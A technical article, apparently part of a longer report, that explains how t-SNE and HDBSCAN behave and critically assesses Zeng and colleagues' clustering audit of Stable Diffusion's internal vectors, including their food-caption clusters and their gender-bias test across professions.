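There is a strong case for starting t-SNE from PCA, and most implementations now do so, according to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*. But a PCA start improves reproducibility much more than accuracy. On the Han data, the layout was nearly the same every time but only weakly related to the original distances. Runs that start the same way can produce the same layout even if it is inaccurate, which limits what an auditor can learn from repeating them.

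PCA may also help less with captions than with cells. In two collections of cells that de Bodt and colleagues examined, the first two PCA directions captured nearly half of the variation. In 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs that a language model had turned into vectors, they captured less than 7%. If caption vectors resemble the Wikipedia vectors, a PCA start will make the map repeatable but will contain little information about where the groups lie relative to one another in the original vectors.

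The most common alternative to t-SNE is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). It differs mainly in having stronger pulling forces relative to its pushing forces, so its clusters are denser and have more white space between them. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, trace this to a computational shortcut in which UMAP calculates the push from only a few randomly chosen dots at a time, making it far weaker than the published formula implies. Kobak and Linderman found that the two methods did about equally badly at getting the overall layout right when both started randomly, and that UMAP's reputation for doing better came from its non-random start.

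### When t-SNE is certain to show the clusters

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE works under certain conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied the early exaggeration phase. They count a set of m points as a cluster if every pair in it has an affinity p_ij of at least 1/(10nm). Given suitable settings and a small enough starting cloud, the cluster's diameter on the map shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

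c · h · (α Σ p_ij + 1/n)

where the sum runs over points outside the cluster, α is the exaggeration factor, h is the step size and c is a constant. The less affinity the cluster has with other points, the tighter it becomes.

The proof doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot, although Linderman and Steinerberger argue that this is extremely unlikely from a random start. They also show that t-SNE in this phase behaves like spectral clustering, an older method that groups points by how well their neighbours connect them. They therefore warn against treating agreement between the two methods as confirmation.

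Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed the gap by tracking the centre of each cluster and proving that the centres stay apart. They call a cluster visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far from each other as they are from any dot outside it. Their theorem guarantees, with high probability, that all clusters become visible if none is very small and each has a number b such that:

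- all squared distances within the cluster are at least b / (1 + γ), and every point has at least 51% of the cluster within squared distance b;
- all squared distances to points in another cluster are at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' values of b.

The number γ is the same for all clusters. The first condition requires distances within a cluster to be roughly equal, and the second requires distances between clusters to be clearly larger. In high dimensions, clusters can meet the second condition even when their centres are much closer together than their radius. For clusters shaped like round bell curves in d dimensions, the radius is about d^(1/2), but the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 81,920 dimensions, that is a separation of about 17 for clusters with a radius of 286.

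The first condition is harder to meet. With 24,700 captions and γ = 0.1, squared distances must be at least 0.91b within a cluster and at least 2b between clusters. But people often describe similar photographs in nearly the same words, so the vectors of those captions are almost identical. Allowing for them requires a much larger γ, which requires a much wider separation between clusters.

The settings in the proofs also differ from those used in practice. Linderman and Steinerberger's proof requires the exaggeration factor times the step size to be about n/10, where n is the number of points. The standard values are 12 and 200, whose product of 2,400 suits roughly 24,000 points. The food captions are at that limit. The LAION sample is about twenty times beyond it, and at that size clusters still shrink, but more slowly. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) points out that theoretical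 results generally let the exaggeration factor grow with the number of points, while in practice it stays at 12.

### Clusters that t-SNE hides

In *t-SNE is not optimized to reveal clusters in data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) looked for real datasets on which t-SNE fails, and found five. The datasets cover space shuttle measurements, engine data from a neural network competition, radar profiles of forests, biological cells and simulated particle collisions, and each has between 58,000 and 11 million points. The affinities had clear clusters in every dataset, with high affinities concentrated within the clusters. Yet after 10,000 steps, ten times the default, three of the maps looked like a single diamond full of tiny fragments, one was almost a plain ball, and one was what the researchers call a "hairball".

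Yang and colleagues then tried to fix the three smallest cases. Changing the perplexity to values from 10 to 150 didn't help, and neither did changing the weight of the tail. Better optimisation algorithms usually found maps with a lower cost, but the clusters remained hidden. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed the clusters clearly, even though its maps scored worse than the t-SNE maps on t-SNE's cost function. In these cases, the cost function itself causes the failure, so running the algorithm longer or optimising better can't fix it. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) also reports maps with a lower cost but less visible clusters.

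These results are consistent with the proofs because the data don't meet the proofs' conditions. Yang and colleagues found that in a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs of points within a cluster had less affinity than Linderman and Steinerberger require. This happens because affinity is close to zero beyond a point's nearest few dozen neighbours, so two points at opposite ends of a large or elongated cluster have practically none. The separation condition of Arora and colleagues failed on every dataset tested, for every γ between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰.

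None of the five datasets came from an image generator, and all are larger than the food set, so we can't use them to estimate how often t-SNE hides clusters of captions. They do show that a map without islands is poor evidence that the vectors have no clusters. Hidden clusters do limited harm to the audit because HDBSCAN doesn't use the map. De Bodt and colleagues generally recommend clustering separately from the map, since a clustering algorithm run on a two-dimensional map will pick up the map's distortions. If t-SNE breaks up a cluster that HDBSCAN finds, its dots will share a colour but be scattered over several places, and an auditor who looks only for islands will miss it.

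## How does HDBSCAN decide what counts as a cluster?

HDBSCAN finds dense groups of vectors without requiring the auditor to specify how many there are. Ricardo Campello, Davoud Moulavi and Jörg Sander introduced the method in 2013. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017), which Zeng and colleagues cite, presents a faster version.

HDBSCAN extends an older method, DBSCAN, which uses one fixed distance. DBSCAN links two points if they are within that distance of each other and both have enough neighbours within it, and each linked set of points is a cluster. This works badly when groups differ in density, because a distance short enough to separate two tight groups may break a looser group into single points. HDBSCAN in effect tries every distance and keeps the clusters that last over a wide range of them.

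### Linking the points

The first step is to measure how crowded the space around each point is. The core distance κ(x) is the distance from point x to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the auditor chooses k. It is short in dense regions and long in sparse ones. HDBSCAN then replaces the ordinary distance d between two points with the mutual reachability distance:

d_mreach(a, b) = max{κ(a), κ(b), d(a, b)}

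Two points therefore count as close only if they are near each other and both have neighbours nearby. Without this change, a few stray points between two groups could link them. The formula makes this less likely by moving points in sparse regions farther from everything else.

Next, HDBSCAN builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n points with the smallest total length. If we remove every link longer than some distance, the points that remain connected form the groups that a slightly modified DBSCAN would find at that distance. The same tree therefore gives the groups for every distance.

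Take seven points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30, and let the core distance be the distance to the second-nearest other point:

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 19 |

Points 0 and 1 are 1 apart, but the core distance of point 0 is 2, so their mutual reachability distance is 2. Points 12 and 30 are 18 apart, but the core distance of point 30 is 19, so their mutual reachability distance is 19. From left to right, the links of the tree have lengths 2, 2, 8, 2, 2 and 19.

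### Choosing the clusters

HDBSCAN now removes the links, longest first, and records the λ (lambda) at which each group breaks up. λ is 1/distance, so a higher λ means a higher density. At λ = 0, all points are in one cluster.

Many breaks only remove a point or two from the edge of a group. To ignore these, the auditor sets a minimum cluster size. If a break cuts off a piece smaller than this, that piece's points drop out and the rest continues as the same cluster. If both pieces are large enough, the cluster ends and two new ones begin. The result is the condensed tree, which has far fewer branches than the full record.

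Each cluster C in the condensed tree gets a stability score:

σ(C) = Σ (λ_max(x) − λ_min)

The sum runs over the cluster's points. λ_min is the value at which the cluster appears, and λ_max(x) is the value at which point x leaves it, because the point drops out or the cluster splits. Large clusters that last over a wide range of densities score highest. HDBSCAN then chooses the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total score. It therefore keeps a cluster whole unless the best clusters inside it have a higher total score.

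In the example, with a minimum cluster size of 3, removing the link of length 19 makes point 30 drop out at λ = 1/19. Removing the link of length 8 splits the other six points into two groups of three at λ = 1/8. Both groups are large enough to count as clusters, and both dissolve at λ = 1/2. Each scores 3 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 1.125, for a total of 2.25. The cluster of all seven points scores 6 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.053, or about 0.80. Because 2.25 is higher, HDBSCAN returns the two clusters {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12} and labels point 30 as noise.

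Because HDBSCAN scores clusters using λ = 1/distance, very tight groups of captions get very high scores. Suppose 50 captions about soup form a cluster at λ = 1. By λ = 2, 38 of them have dropped out one by one, and the remaining 12 split into two sets of six near-identical captions, which hold together until λ = 20. The soup cluster scores at most 50 × (2 − 1) = 50, while each small set scores 6 × (20 − 2) = 108. HDBSCAN therefore returns the two small sets and labels the other 38 captions as noise. To avoid this, an auditor should remove near-duplicates before clustering.

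HDBSCAN labels a caption as noise when the caption belongs to none of the chosen clusters at the density where those clusters exist, so a noise caption isn't necessarily strange. HDBSCAN can also compute a separate outlier score for each point.

### The two main settings

The minimum cluster size is the fewest points a group can have and still count as a cluster. The number of neighbours k used in the core distance, usually called minimum samples, controls how crowded a region must be to count as dense.

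Small changes to either can remove a cluster. If the minimum cluster size in the example is 4 instead of 3, the split at λ = 1/8 no longer counts, because both pieces are too small. The only cluster left is the one that contains all seven points. By default HDBSCAN never returns that cluster, so every point becomes noise.

Raising minimum samples from 2 to 3 has the same result for a different reason. Each group has only three members, so the third-nearest other point always lies in the opposite group. The core distances of the first six points rise from 1 or 2 to between 8 and 10, so the gap of 8 between the groups no longer stands out. As λ increases, the outermost points drop out first, and points 2 and 10, on either side of the gap, stay linked the longest. A group needs more members than the value of minimum samples to count as dense on its own.

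The widely used Python package hdbscan sets minimum samples equal to the minimum cluster size unless the user chooses otherwise, so an auditor who raises the minimum cluster size also raises minimum samples. Its documentation shows the effect on a small collection of handwritten digits. Raising the minimum cluster size from 15 to 30 merges some of the clusters. At 60, only two clusters are left and most digits are noise. But if the user keeps minimum samples at 15, a minimum cluster size of 60 gives nearly the original clusters, without the smallest ones. With minimum samples at 1, most digits are in a cluster. The R version, *hdbscan*, uses a single number for both settings.

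No value of minimum samples is right for every dataset. Zain explains in *Interactive Hierarchical Label Discovery* (2025) that a small value gives a very local measure of density but picks up random irregularities in the data, while a large value smooths these out but averages over regions that may really differ.

Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026), in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, give a larger example. They turned photographs of 30 bird and 30 mammal species into vectors with an image-recognition model, made t-SNE maps from the vectors, and ran HDBSCAN on the maps. With 200 photographs of each species, a minimum cluster size of 15 and minimum samples of 5, they got 33 bird clusters and 37 mammal clusters on average, close to the true 30. They then made the numbers of photographs very uneven, from a few dozen for some species to several thousand for others:

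| Minimum cluster size | Minimum samples | Bird clusters | Mammal clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 415 | 304 |
| 100 | 30 | 43 | 44 |
| 150 | 50 | 36 | 39 |

The larger settings come much closer to 30, but they miss rare species. With a minimum cluster size of 150, HDBSCAN labeled as noise about 70% of the photographs of bird species with fewer than 150 pictures, and put the other 30% in clusters of other species.

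Caption collections are probably uneven too, since some subjects are far more common than others. An auditor faces the same trade-off, but the small groups matter more. A setting that gives a manageable number of clusters can discard an unexpected association that shows up in only 40 captions, while one that keeps it may also return hundreds of fragments to label.

Some of those fragments are informative, though. Markoff and colleagues deliberately used DBSCAN to split the species further, and one of them looked through 643 of the resulting sub-clusters. In 46% of the sub-clusters, all or nearly all the photographs shared a visible trait. 26% shared a biological trait, such as young animals or dark fur, and 20% shared a feature of the picture, such as a snowy background or an infrared camera. The other 54% had no trait that was easy to see. An auditor who chooses fine-grained settings should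 expect many clusters without an obvious label, and some that reflect a scene's composition rather than its content.

The result also depends on how clusters are selected and whether a single cluster is allowed. The standard selection method tends to produce one or two large clusters and several small ones. An alternative, leaf selection, takes the clusters at the ends of the condensed tree's branches and gives many small, uniform groups. Unless the package's option to allow a single cluster is turned on, HDBSCAN returns either no clusters or at least two, so it cannot return the captions as one group without subdivisions.

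The right settings therefore depend on how small a group the auditor wants to catch and how many false leads they have time to check. The best an auditor can do is try a range of settings and report what changes. Zeng and colleagues don't state their settings, but one of their food clusters is numbered 136. The package numbers clusters from 0, so they found at least 137. With 24,700 captions, the average cluster has at most about 180. We can't tell how many of these clusters would remain with a larger minimum cluster size.

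They also don't state which distance HDBSCAN used. The package uses straight-line distance by default, according to *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_* by McInnes, Astels and Healy. The choice matters because straight-line distance depends only on the difference between two vectors, so the part of each vector that comes from the shared seed cancels out. Cosine distance is affected by that part but ignores the vectors' lengths, which do affect straight-line distance.

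### The problem with the full vectors

HDBSCAN can run on the full vectors, on the two coordinates of the t-SNE map, or on something in between. Zeng and colleagues ran it on the full 81,920-dimensional vectors, so their square-plate cluster can't be an artefact of the map, but clustering in so many dimensions has its own difficulty.

In high dimensions, distances tend to become nearly equal, an effect known as distance concentration. Suppose each coordinate of each point is an independent random number from a standard bell curve. In d dimensions, the average distance between two points is about √(2d), while the standard deviation stays close to 1 however large d is:

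| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 52% |
| 50 | 10 | 10% |
| 81,920 | 405 | 0.25% |

The last row is a worst case. The numbers in an H-space vector aren't independent, and de Bodt and colleagues note that real data often vary along far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. Real groups also differ systematically, which moves them apart even where random variation dominates. Zeng and colleagues don't address how severe concentration is in H-space, which would have to be measured.

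Concentration of distances mainly causes HDBSCAN to label too many points as noise. To separate two groups, the algorithm has to shorten the permitted distance until no link joins them. In two dimensions, members of a dense group still have plenty of neighbours within that distance. In many dimensions, distances within a group may be only slightly shorter than distances between groups, so by the time the last link between the groups breaks, most members have also lost their neighbours and dropped out.

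umap-learn's *Using UMAP for Clustering* shows this with the 70,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. The tutorial first reduces the images from 784 pixel values to 50 numbers with PCA, then runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 500 and minimum samples of 10. It measures success with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the clusters match the ten digits perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. HDBSCAN assigned only 17% of the images to a cluster. Those assignments were almost perfect, with an index of 0.998, but counting the noise points as one more cluster brought the index down to 0.05.

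If the food captions behave similarly, the clusters Zeng and colleagues found are probably real groups in the vectors but may cover only a small part of the collection. Zeng and colleagues don't report what share of captions HDBSCAN left as noise. That is the most useful figure missing from the audit, because without it we can't tell whether the clusters describe how the model represents food captions in general or only a few unusually dense pockets. If HDBSCAN labels too many captions as noise, an auditor can lower minimum samples, as hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests, though it also warns that the data may simply be noisy.

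### The case for reducing the vectors first

The clustering improved greatly when the same tutorial used UMAP to reduce the digits further, to two dimensions, and ran HDBSCAN with the same settings. HDBSCAN then assigned 99% of the images to a cluster, and the adjusted Rand index rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Accuracy among the assigned images fell from 0.998 to 0.93, a small loss given that nearly every image was now in a cluster.

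HDBSCAN also did well on Markoff and colleagues' t-SNE maps. They scored each result with the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when each cluster contains one species and each species falls in one cluster. With the best image model, HDBSCAN scored about 0.94 and labeled only about 1% of the photographs as noise.

*Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance* (Amate, Lounissi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation study in which UMAP markedly improved HDBSCAN's performance but made little difference to two other clustering algorithms. This fits the explanation above, since HDBSCAN depends more directly on density than most methods.

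Reducing the number of dimensions isn't enough by itself. When Markoff and colleagues averaged over all their clustering algorithms, t-SNE maps scored 0.737, but two-dimensional PCA maps scored 0.372. Different species can overlap in the two directions that PCA keeps. t-SNE and UMAP do part of the clustering before HDBSCAN starts, because they pull each point towards its nearest neighbours, which makes groups denser and the gaps between them wider.

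### The case against clustering the map

The way t-SNE helps HDBSCAN is also the main objection to clustering the map, because HDBSCAN looks for differences in density and t-SNE changes density. Its adaptive widths spread out dense groups and tighten sparse ones, and its heavy-tailed curve adds white space between groups. Wider gaps lower a cluster's λ_min, which raises its stability score. A reader can't tell from the two coordinates alone which gaps come from the vectors and which from t-SNE.

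Markoff and colleagues accept this point despite their results. They write that the clusters HDBSCAN finds in t-SNE coordinates partly reflect the projection, and they treat the two methods as one combined workflow. The UMAP tutorial likewise calls the practice "somewhat controversial" and warns that both t-SNE and UMAP can split a single cluster into several. Amate and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because the results vary between runs and depend heavily on the settings.

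In the benchmarks that favour this method, the researchers knew in advance that the data contained groups, such as ten digits or 30 species, and measured how well the clusters matched them. A method that exaggerates groups will do well on such tests because the groups are real. So these tests provide little evidence about how often the method reports groups in data that have none. This matters for an audit because an auditor searching for unspecified biases doesn't know whether there are any groups to find. When Wattenberg and colleagues mapped random points with a very low perplexity, t-SNE produced convincing clumps, and HDBSCAN could well report such clumps as clusters.

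Reducing the data before clustering doesn't always improve the results, either. *Efficient Estimation of High Information Projections using Nearest Neighbours* (2026) compared five reduction methods with four clustering algorithms, including HDBSCAN. On the datasets with more dimensions, only the paper's own new method improved the average result for all four algorithms. Amate and colleagues also describe a study of biomedical data in which PCA often matched or outperformed t-SNE and UMAP, and no combination of methods reliably recovered the true classes. That study didn't include HDBSCAN, so it is stronger evidence against reduction in general than against using t-SNE with HDBSCAN.

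### A middle course

The 81,920 dimensions can also be reduced to more than two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), which clusters the internal numbers of a radio receiver's neural network, cites advice from Healy and McInnes to reduce the data to between 4 and 10 dimensions. With more dimensions, the reduction algorithm is less likely to split groups or push unrelated ones together. De Bodt and colleagues call the results so far for 5 to 10 dimensions promising but say they need more testing.

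This rules out the usual fast version of t-SNE, which Markoff and colleagues note is limited in practice to two or three dimensions. UMAP has no such limit. For clustering, the UMAP tutorial recommends using 30 neighbours per point instead of the usual 15, because a small number is more likely to turn random variation into clusters.

If HDBSCAN leaves too many captions as noise, the auditor misses groups but can mostly trust those that remain. Running HDBSCAN on a map gives more groups, but the auditor has to check whether each one exists in the full vectors. A sensible approach is to treat the clusters from the full vectors as the main result, report the share of captions left as noise, and use a reduction to 5 or 10 dimensions to look for further candidates. The auditor can then check whether each candidate's captions are closer to one another in the full vectors than to the captions around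 them.

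## What did the audit of Stable Diffusion find?

The audit produced a map of food captions, a closer view of the soups, and a map of captions from the web. Zeng and colleagues presented the food map in 2024 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and added the other two in *SCALEX*. Both papers report a separate test for gender bias. That test doesn't use clusters, but it is the only part of the work that compares H-space distances with a count of what the images show.

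### The food clusters

Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Food-500 Cap*, built the food collection to test how well models that combine images and text handle food. They took 50 photographs of each of 494 dishes and hired a company to write one caption per photograph, averaging about 19 words. The annotators had to name the dish and were told to describe everything visible, including the container's colour, shape and pattern. One caption describes five pieces of tofu "in a long white plate".

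Zeng and colleagues named ten prominent clusters of these captions:

| What the captions share | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Type of dish | sandwiches and bread; pies; salads; stir-fried noodles; seafood boils |
| Container | pots with soup; takeout boxes; square plates; rectangular plates |
| Ingredient | purple vegetables, especially purple cabbage |

Most of this is unsurprising for captions that name the dish. The soups also lay close together on the map, with the noodles nearby. More surprisingly, rectangular plates had their own cluster, separate from the one whose captions share only a square plate. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model clearly distinguishes the two shapes, though the annotators' instructions to describe containers may also have contributed to the separation.

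The square-plate cluster isn't yet evidence of a bias. ChatGPT identified the common feature from the captions alone, so the captions must mention or strongly imply square plates. Neither paper reports how often Stable Diffusion draws square plates when the caption doesn't mention the plate's shape.

The researchers picked the ten clusters in the table from at least 137 and don't explain how they chose them, so we can't infer that containers define four in ten of all the clusters.

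The food map in *SCALEX* probably shows the same clustering as the 2024 map, made from the same seed, and is almost certainly not independent confirmation of it. HDBSCAN numbers its clusters anew in each run, and a different seed would change the vectors and very probably the numbering. But nine of the ten named clusters have the same number in both papers. For example, square plates are cluster 8 and purple vegetables are cluster 136 in both. Only the seafood boil changes, from 144 to 82, without explanation.

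### How ChatGPT named the clusters

Having ChatGPT name the clusters is quick, and anyone can check a label by reading the captions. But Zeng and colleagues don't give the instructions they used for naming the clusters, or say how many captions ChatGPT received or whether anyone checked its answers.

Cluster labels need checking because a language model will usually find something in common among any set of captions. A useful label has to fit most captions in the cluster and few outside it. If 90% of the captions in cluster 8 mentioned a square plate and only 2% of the others did, "square plate" would be a good label. If half of all square-plate captions lay elsewhere on the map, the cluster would need a more specific description.

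Showing that the captions share only a square plate is harder than establishing the label, because it requires ruling out every other shared feature. The captions might also share a cuisine, if some cuisines use square plates more often than others. Ma and colleagues sorted the dishes into seven groups by origin, such as Japanese, Indian or Latin American. An auditor could use these groups to check whether one cuisine is unusually common in the cluster, but Zeng and colleagues don't report doing so.

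### The soups

For a closer view, Zeng and colleagues kept only a selection of soups and compared their positions on the map. "Chicken soup" and "chicken noodle soup" overlapped heavily, while "cream of mushroom" and "cream of broccoli" were clearly separate. Asian soups tended to be near the top of the map and Western soups near the bottom.

The researchers take the overlap as a sign of confusion, but they don't report whether the model generates one chicken soup when prompted for the other. They also suggest that the split between Asian and Western soups may reflect a "latent cultural representation".

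Both observations come from looking at the map. The papers give no measure of how much any two soups overlap, and each soup contributes only about 50 dots. The geographical pattern is the weaker observation because it concerns the overall layout, which t-SNE preserves much less reliably than close neighbours. Even if the pattern also exists in the full vectors, it needn't reflect culture, because Asian and Western soups often differ in their ingredients and bowls, and the captions describe both.

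An auditor could learn more by counting how many of the ten captions nearest to each soup caption, by distance between their full vectors, describe a soup from the same region. Comparing only soups with similar ingredients would then show whether region makes a difference apart from ingredients.

### Half a million captions from the web

Zeng and colleagues repeated the clustering on 500,000 random captions from LAION. The clusters they name are weddings, phone cases, bathrooms, basketball, glasses, rings, boots, patterned fabric, wall stickers, posters, magazines, food and group photos. HDBSCAN numbers clusters from 0, and the highest number among these is 284, so it found at least 285 clusters.

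These are all ordinary subjects or kinds of picture, and many are things people sell online. They show that the method can sort a large, messy collection into recognisable topics. But the researchers report nothing as surprising as the square plates, and no association that anyone might call a bias.

The web map also shows how much the clusters depend on the collection. One of its prominent clusters is labeled "food", while the food captions alone split into well over a hundred groups. An unusual association within one subject could easily disappear in a general collection, where differences between subjects, such as boots and bathrooms, are much larger. An auditor looking for such associations may do better with many captions on one subject than with a few on every subject.

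### Adding a cluster to a picture

The most direct evidence that the clusters relate to images comes from generating pictures with and without a cluster's average vector added. Zeng and colleagues did this for the prompt "a photo of food" with seed 0. Adding the square-plate vector produced food on a square plate, adding the sandwich vector produced bread, and adding the soup-pot vector produced pots. Adding the square-plate and soup-pot vectors together produced a square pot.

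In *SCALEX* they also subtracted the square-plate average, which removed the features associated with the plate and kept other parts of the picture.

The pictures are striking, especially the square pot, which combines two features in a way the researchers could hardly have produced by copying a typical image from either cluster. But the check relies on a handful of example images. The papers don't say how many pictures the researchers made, how often the feature appeared, or how strongly they applied the averages.

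Even with more pictures, this check would support the cluster's label much more than the claim that its captions form a natural group in H-space. It shows that the cluster's average vector carries information about square plates. But adding the average of 100 captions that mention square plates, taken from all over the map, might also produce a square plate, because the differences between the dishes would largely cancel while the effect of the plates would remain. Comparing the cluster's average with the average of square-plate captions from outside the cluster would help to separate the two claims.

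### The gender test

The gender test starts from a concept that the researchers chose in advance. Zeng and colleagues used ChatGPT to write prompts about people in ten professions, and list ten prompts for each, such as "A pilot inspecting the aircraft before departure." Each prompt has a neutral, a female and a male version. For each prompt they computed

Δ = d(h_female, h_neutral) − d(h_male, h_neutral)

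where h is the H-space vector of each version and d is cosine distance. If Δ is positive, the neutral version is closer to the male one. They averaged Δ for each profession, generated images from the neutral prompts, and had CLIP classify the people in them. Zeng and colleagues later did the same for SDXL:

| Profession | Δ, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Women in images | Δ, SDXL | Women in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
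| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58.33% | 0.0107 | 60.00% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 41.67% | 0.0172 | 33.33% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 11.67% | 0.0185 | 3.33% |
| Lawyer | 0.0145 | 25.00% | 0.0398 | 10.00% |
| Farmer | 0.0153 | 23.33% | 0.0472 | 10.00% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45.00% | 0.0371 | 23.33% |
| Police officer | 0.0295 | 10.00% | 0.0616 | 6.67% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 1.67% | 0.0428 | 6.67% |
| Construction worker | 0.0428 | 1.67% | 0.0736 | 0.00% |
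| Pilot | 0.0470 | 1.67% | 0.0917 | 0.00% |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correlation between Δ and the share of women is about −0.86, so professions whose neutral prompt lies closer to the male version in H-space usually have fewer women in their images. This estimate is rough because it comes from only ten professions (95% confidence interval about −0.97 to −0.50). The correlation is weaker for SDXL, at about −0.69 (interval −0.92 to −0.11).

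The distance Δ separates professions at the extremes better than it ranks those in the middle. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, chefs, lawyers, farmers and doctors have similar Δ values, between 0.0138 and 0.0170, but the share of women ranges from 12% for chefs to 45% for doctors.

### How reliable are the image counts?

CLIP classifies an image by whether it is closer to the phrase "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman". Zeng and colleagues labelled 1,800 generated images by hand, and CLIP's labels matched theirs on 96%. This is accurate enough for the large differences in the table. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/60, which suggests 60 images per profession. A 4% error rate would then affect two or three images in each group, so the difference between one female engineer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four in SDXL means very little.

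Four of the hundred prompts listed as neutral contain a gendered pronoun. A teacher organises a field trip "with her students", a lawyer sits "at his desk", and two scientist prompts use "his" and "her" respectively. Four prompts are too few to explain the overall pattern, but they could shift individual figures. If each prompt produced six images, and all six for the teacher with "her students" showed women, then women would make up 54% of the images from the other nine teacher prompts, compared with 58% across all ten.

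The choice of prompts matters more. Gupta and Brown generated 100 images of teachers with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another 100 with SDXL, using shorter prompts such as "a photo of a teacher" and "a headshot of a teacher". At least three quarters of the teachers were men in both sets. Zeng and colleagues' prompts include a teacher reading aloud to children in an elementary classroom and another leading an art class, and these details may well lead the model to generate more women. Nearly all the engineers and construction workers were men in both studies. The percentages in the table therefore depend on the prompts used and aren't fixed properties of the model.

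### Is SDXL more biased?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that SDXL has a stronger gender bias than Stable Diffusion 1.5, because its Δ is larger for every profession and its images show fewer women. The image counts support this, since the share of women falls from 22% to 15% on average and falls in eight of the ten professions. Gupta and Brown used different prompts and a different classifier, and also found that men made up a larger share of the people in SDXL's images (81.0%) than in Stable Diffusion 1.5's (77.0%).

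SDXL's larger distances add little evidence that it is more biased. Its vectors have 16 times as many numbers and come from a different network, so the same Δ need not mean the same amount of bias, and the table shows that it doesn't. SDXL has a Δ of 0.0107 for teachers and draws 60% of them as women, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a smaller Δ of 0.0088 for scientists and draws 42% of them as women. Δ can help an auditor compare professions within one model, but not across models.

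### Other wordings and other captions

A distance that changed whenever someone reworded the prompt would be of little use. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five other ways of expressing gender and correlated the new values of Δ with the original ones:

| Wording | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| "man" or "woman" | 0.84 to 0.92 | at least 0.96 |
| "she is a doctor" or "he is a doctor" | 0.84 to 0.92 | at least 0.96 |
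| "a doctor who is a woman" or "man" | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.66 |
| First names, such as Sarah or John | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| "Ms." or "Mr." with a surname | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The result changes little with the prompt's wording for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but much more for SDXL. In SDXL, even "a doctor who is a woman", which states the gender outright, gives a noticeably different pattern. The researchers suggest that first names also carry information about age and culture, and that titles are weaker signs of gender. That may explain the results for names and titles, but not the low figure for "who is a woman".

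The researchers also used distances to rank captions that have no male and female versions. ChatGPT wrote 20 descriptions of hair, and they measured how far each was from "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". They subtracted one distance from the other because a caption may be far from both for reasons unrelated to gender. For example, if both portraits come out in black and white, any caption that produces a colour picture will be far from both.

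A bald head with a groomed beard was closest to the male portrait, and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closest to the female one. Zeng and colleagues again classified images with CLIP and found that captions closer to the female portrait produced more images of women. They describe the correlation as strong but don't give a figure. Part of it is weak evidence of bias, since a caption that mentions a beard nearly states the person's gender. They made a similar ranking for race, in which a curly afro was closest to an "African" person, but they don't report checking that ranking against generated images.

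### What the gender test supports

The gender test is good evidence that distances in H-space can reflect how a model fills in a missing detail, at least when the auditor compares versions of the same prompt. Independent evidence comes from *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023), which took captions containing "person" or "people", made male and female versions by replacing that word, and generated images from all the captions with the same seed. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, the neutral caption's image was consistently more similar to the male caption's image than to the female caption's.

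Wu and colleagues also compared representations inside the model, though not in H-space. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the neutral captions were already closer to the male ones in the text encoder's output, with an average cosine similarity of 0.931, against 0.909 for the female ones. The gap was similar at the end of the denoising process, at 0.798 against 0.770. So some of the difference that Zeng and colleagues measured in H-space may come from the text encoder. They don't report Δ for the text vectors, which would have shown how much of the difference existed before the image network ran.

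The same study found that the layout of the picture and how often objects not mentioned in the prompt appear both vary with the gender in the prompt. Δ may therefore reflect a change of setting as well as a change in the person, which makes it a less pure measure of gender but not a worse predictor of the images.

The gender test doesn't show whether the clusters on the food map are real, because it uses neither t-SNE nor HDBSCAN. Its result could have been the same even if every cluster were an artefact. The test also compares versions of one prompt that differ by only a word or two, which removes most other differences between the vectors, while the food map compares thousands of captions that differ in dish, colour, container and layout all at once.

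An accurate targeted comparison does not guarantee meaningful clusters, as another study shows. Korada and colleagues found that their clusters of H-space vectors did not separate men from women, then trained a small network to translate the vectors into CLIP's space. Gender formed clear clusters there, although race and age remained mixed together. H-space therefore contained information about gender that clustering it directly had failed to reveal. Their set-up was too different to show that the food clusters are wrong.

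### What the papers leave out

The workshop paper and the preprint of *SCALEX* omit most of what a reader would need to judge the clusters or repeat the clustering exactly:

| Missing detail | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size, minimum samples and distance | whether the clusters survive other reasonable settings |
| Share of captions left as noise points | how much of each collection the clusters describe |
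| Number and sizes of the clusters | whether the named ones are typical |
| t-SNE's perplexity and starting positions | how much the layout owes to the settings |
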